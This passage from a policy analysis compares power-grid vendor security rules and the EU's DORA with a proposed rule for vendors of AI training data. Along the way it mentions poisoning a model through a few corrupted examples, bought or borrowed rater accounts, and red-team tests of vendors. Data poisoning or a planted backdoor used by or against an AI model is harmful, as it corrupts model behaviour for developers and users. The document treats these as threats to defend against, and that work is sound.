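DORA also lets regulators directly supervise suppliers that many financial firms depend on. On 18 November 2025 the European supervisory authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers, using data from firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology specialists, as TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports.

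A lead overseer can demand documents from these suppliers, inspect their premises and recommend changes, including to their subcontracting. A supplier that refuses to provide information, admit inspectors or report on its response to recommendations faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months. A supplier doesn't face this penalty for rejecting a recommendation, but supervisors can still put pressure on it through its customers.

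DORA could also affect AI developers, because a bank that uses OpenAI's models for a critical function may need these terms in its contract with OpenAI. But a vendor whose workers rated the model's answers a year earlier probably would not count as a subcontractor, since it does not help run the service.

### Evidence on cost and effect

No published study appears to show that CIP-004, CIP-013 or DORA has reduced breaches. Such an effect would be hard to measure because serious attacks on power grids are rare, DORA has applied for less than two years, and there is no similar group of companies outside either set of rules to use as a comparison. Better reporting can also make breaches appear to increase.

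There is more evidence on compliance. FERC's audit staff found several gaps in utilities' plans, which helped persuade FERC to issue Order No. 912. In the European supervisors' 2024 trial of DORA's registers, only 6.5% of almost 1,000 passed every data check. Half of the others failed fewer than five of 116 checks, so many of the errors may have been minor. The trial was voluntary and took place before the law applied, but it suggests that even large regulated firms find it hard to list their suppliers accurately.

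The most useful evidence on cost comes from FERC's abandoned proposal to have utilities check whether the information vendors gave them was complete and accurate. In comments and at a workshop in March 2025, utilities and other participants objected that auditors would have no clear way to judge compliance, that utilities had little influence over vendors, and that outside audits were expensive. Publicly owned utilities called the proposal unduly costly and unmanageable.

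Utilities had an interest in stressing the burden, but nobody disputed that relying only on vendors' answers was a security risk. FERC dropped the requirement to check those answers and encouraged utilities to do so voluntarily. It also saw potential value in a central service for sharing information about vendors, so that utilities wouldn't each have to ask the same questions. Amazon Web Services, itself a supplier, had supported the proposal and recommended using existing security certificates.

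NERC can fine grid companies up to $1 million a day, according to AssurX (2023), and the legal maximum rises with inflation. In 2019, NERC announced a $10 million penalty against an unnamed company for 127 violations of its security standards. That case came before CIP-013 took effect, so it doesn't show how the newer vendor terms are enforced. No penalty against a critical supplier under DORA appears to be public yet.

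Vendors face extra work even when regulators cannot fine them. Morgan Lewis warns that during an audit, a utility may need a vendor to provide documents overnight and experts to explain them. Auditors will often treat a utility's failure to prove compliance as a violation, so the utility will want a written commitment from the vendor to cooperate. There appear to be no figures on how many small suppliers have given up such customers because of the extra work.

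DORA's audit rights have caused disagreements too. In September 2025 someone asked ESMA (2025) whether a contract could limit audits to a set number, such as one a year. ESMA answered that DORA does not limit how firms implement their audit arrangements, but the right itself must remain unrestricted for critical functions. In another question, which supervisors rejected, the submitter claimed that Finnish telecommunications law prevented operators from giving customers the required access (EIOPA, *DORA 134*). Both questions show that an audit right can conflict with a supplier's other duties, though neither proves that a supplier has refused an audit.

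Sharing audits reduces some of these conflicts. DORA's supplementary rules allow firms with the same supplier to audit it together, and groups of European financial firms had already done this with large cloud companies. The supplier then has to explain its controls only once. Each firm must still check that the joint audit covers the service it uses, because it remains responsible for its own compliance.

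### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

CIP-004-7 is practical partly because few outsiders need access to a control system. Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. If each had lived in two places during the previous seven years, checking them all would take 60,000 local record searches, many in countries where the vendor could not lawfully or reliably get the records. NERC treats failing to assess four or more people before giving them access as severe, and a data vendor that checked 99.9% of 30,000 contractors would still miss 30.

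A background check that stays valid for seven years is also of little use for a rater who stays three weeks. CIP-004-7 does not require a utility to confirm that the person who passed the check is the one logging in each day. Colleagues in a control room would notice if a stranger took that person's place, but nobody on Outlier would notice the switch.

The 24-hour deadline for removing access would transfer better to AI data vendors, because a platform can close accounts automatically when a project ends. But many freelancers stop accepting tasks without resigning, so an AI rule would also have to require platforms to close accounts left unused for a set number of days. That would leave fewer old accounts to sell.

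AI developers have no agreed list of critical systems. Grid regulators can judge importance by physical measures, such as a power plant's output. The amount of data a vendor supplies is a poor guide to its importance, because a backdoor may need only a few poisoned examples. A small vendor that writes examples of how a model should refuse dangerous requests may be more important than a large one that labels street signs.

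DORA's direct supervision may suit AI data work in one respect, because a regulator could cover much of the market by supervising a few large vendors such as Mercor, Scale and Surge. But having few vendors makes it harder for a developer to leave one. Unlike a bank moving its records to another cloud company, a developer that leaves a data vendor may also lose the specialists who know the project. Many of these specialists probably work for other vendors already, so a useful exit plan would make it easy for them to continue the project through a competitor.

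The largest AI developers may provide much of a vendor's income, so they are less likely than utilities to lack bargaining power. They can also check more of what they buy. For example, they can test labels using questions with known answers, whereas a utility may have no practical way to confirm a vendor's account of how it makes its software. FERC's reasons for not requiring such checks are therefore weaker for training data.

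A public register would conflict with vendors' secrecy about their clients, but one like DORA's would not, because it goes to supervisors rather than the public. Developers would have to trust the regulator with a supplier list that competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to have.

### A possible rule for AI data vendors

A workable rule could combine the power grid rules' focus on access with DORA's registers and contract terms. It would apply mainly to developers of the most capable models, which existing AI laws identify. These developers would have to control their vendors. Large vendors that serve several developers would also have to report serious breaches directly to a regulator.

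The rule would set three levels of vetting based on what an account can read, export or change, as in the earlier example of labellers, raters and administrators. Administrators would undergo checks similar to those for outside engineers under CIP-004-7. As on the grid, a vendor that could not complete a check would document why, and the developer would then decide whether to reduce the worker's access.

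The lowest level should still have some protection. In March 2026 FERC approved stronger rules for low-impact grid systems, partly because an attacker who reaches many of them at once can do serious harm (Federal Register, 2026). An attacker with many ordinary rater accounts poses a similar danger, so the developer would still have to test all the data it buys.

Each developer would also file a confidential register of its vendors and their subcontractors, listing the countries where they work, what access they have, and the outside services that hold the developer's data or credentials. The regulator could use the registers to find vendors and software that several developers share. After an attack like the one on LiteLLM, it could warn each affected developer without naming the others. The register should contain no workers' names or identity documents, so that its theft would not expose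 another archive like Mercor's.

The rule would require the developer to obtain certain terms in every contract for confidential or safety-related work, whereas CIP-013-2 does not require utilities to obtain such terms.

| Subject | Minimum contract term |
|---|---|
| Incident notice | The vendor reports intrusions, lent accounts and deliberately false work within 48 hours of learning of them |
| Access | The vendor removes a worker's access within 24 hours of the end of their work, and closes unused accounts |
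| Subcontractors | The vendor names them to the developer, and they give the developer and regulator direct inspection rights |
| False or unauthorised work | The vendor identifies everything the account produced or changed, and replaces it at its own expense |
| Help after an incident | The vendor provides logs and expert help at a price agreed in advance |
| Exit | The vendor returns the data and provenance records, and lets workers continue the project through another vendor |

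These terms would apply to new and renewed contracts. FERC has also avoided making utilities renegotiate existing contracts, and a sudden change could interrupt projects for little benefit. A developer with a long contract should still have to meet the requirements by a fixed date, or vendors could delay compliance for years by extending old contracts.

Vendors with several covered customers would have one shared audit a year. If ten developers each audited the same 20 vendors separately, the vendors would face 200 audits instead of 20. An independent auditor would give each customer the findings on shared systems and a private report on its own project. The auditor would keep prices and client names out of the shared findings because the customers are competitors.

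The audit should include practical tests similar to the shared security tests under DORA. With the vendor's advance consent, testers could try to buy an account, use somebody else's account or submit false labels on a project set up for the test. AlgorithmWatch's reporters tried some of this from outside. Official testers could also see whether and how quickly the vendor detected the attempt, which a certificate normally does not show. Testers should use accounts created for the tests, so that no real worker loses pay or faces an investigation.

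Small vendors would need some relief, because a $50,000 audit would take 5% of a vendor's revenue if it earned $1 million a year but only 0.05% if it earned $100 million. If such costs drove small vendors out, developers would depend even more on the large ones. A small vendor could avoid most of the cost by working entirely on the developer's platform, where the developer controls access and keeps the logs.

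Enforcement abroad would depend mainly on contracts. Even under DORA, the lead overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities don't object. A developer could require a foreign vendor to consent to inspections before giving it any confidential work, but it could not prevent a government from objecting. If a government did object, the vendor would have to accept remote inspections or take only less sensitive projects.

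The regulator could also phase in the rule to produce the evidence missing for grids and banks. It could test a group of vendors before the rule took effect, then introduce the shared audits for half of them, chosen at random, a year before the rest. If the audited vendors became better at detecting borrowed accounts and false labels and the others did not, the audits would probably be the reason. The regulator could also compare the two groups to see how much longer hiring took, how many honest workers were rejected and how much each vendor spent.
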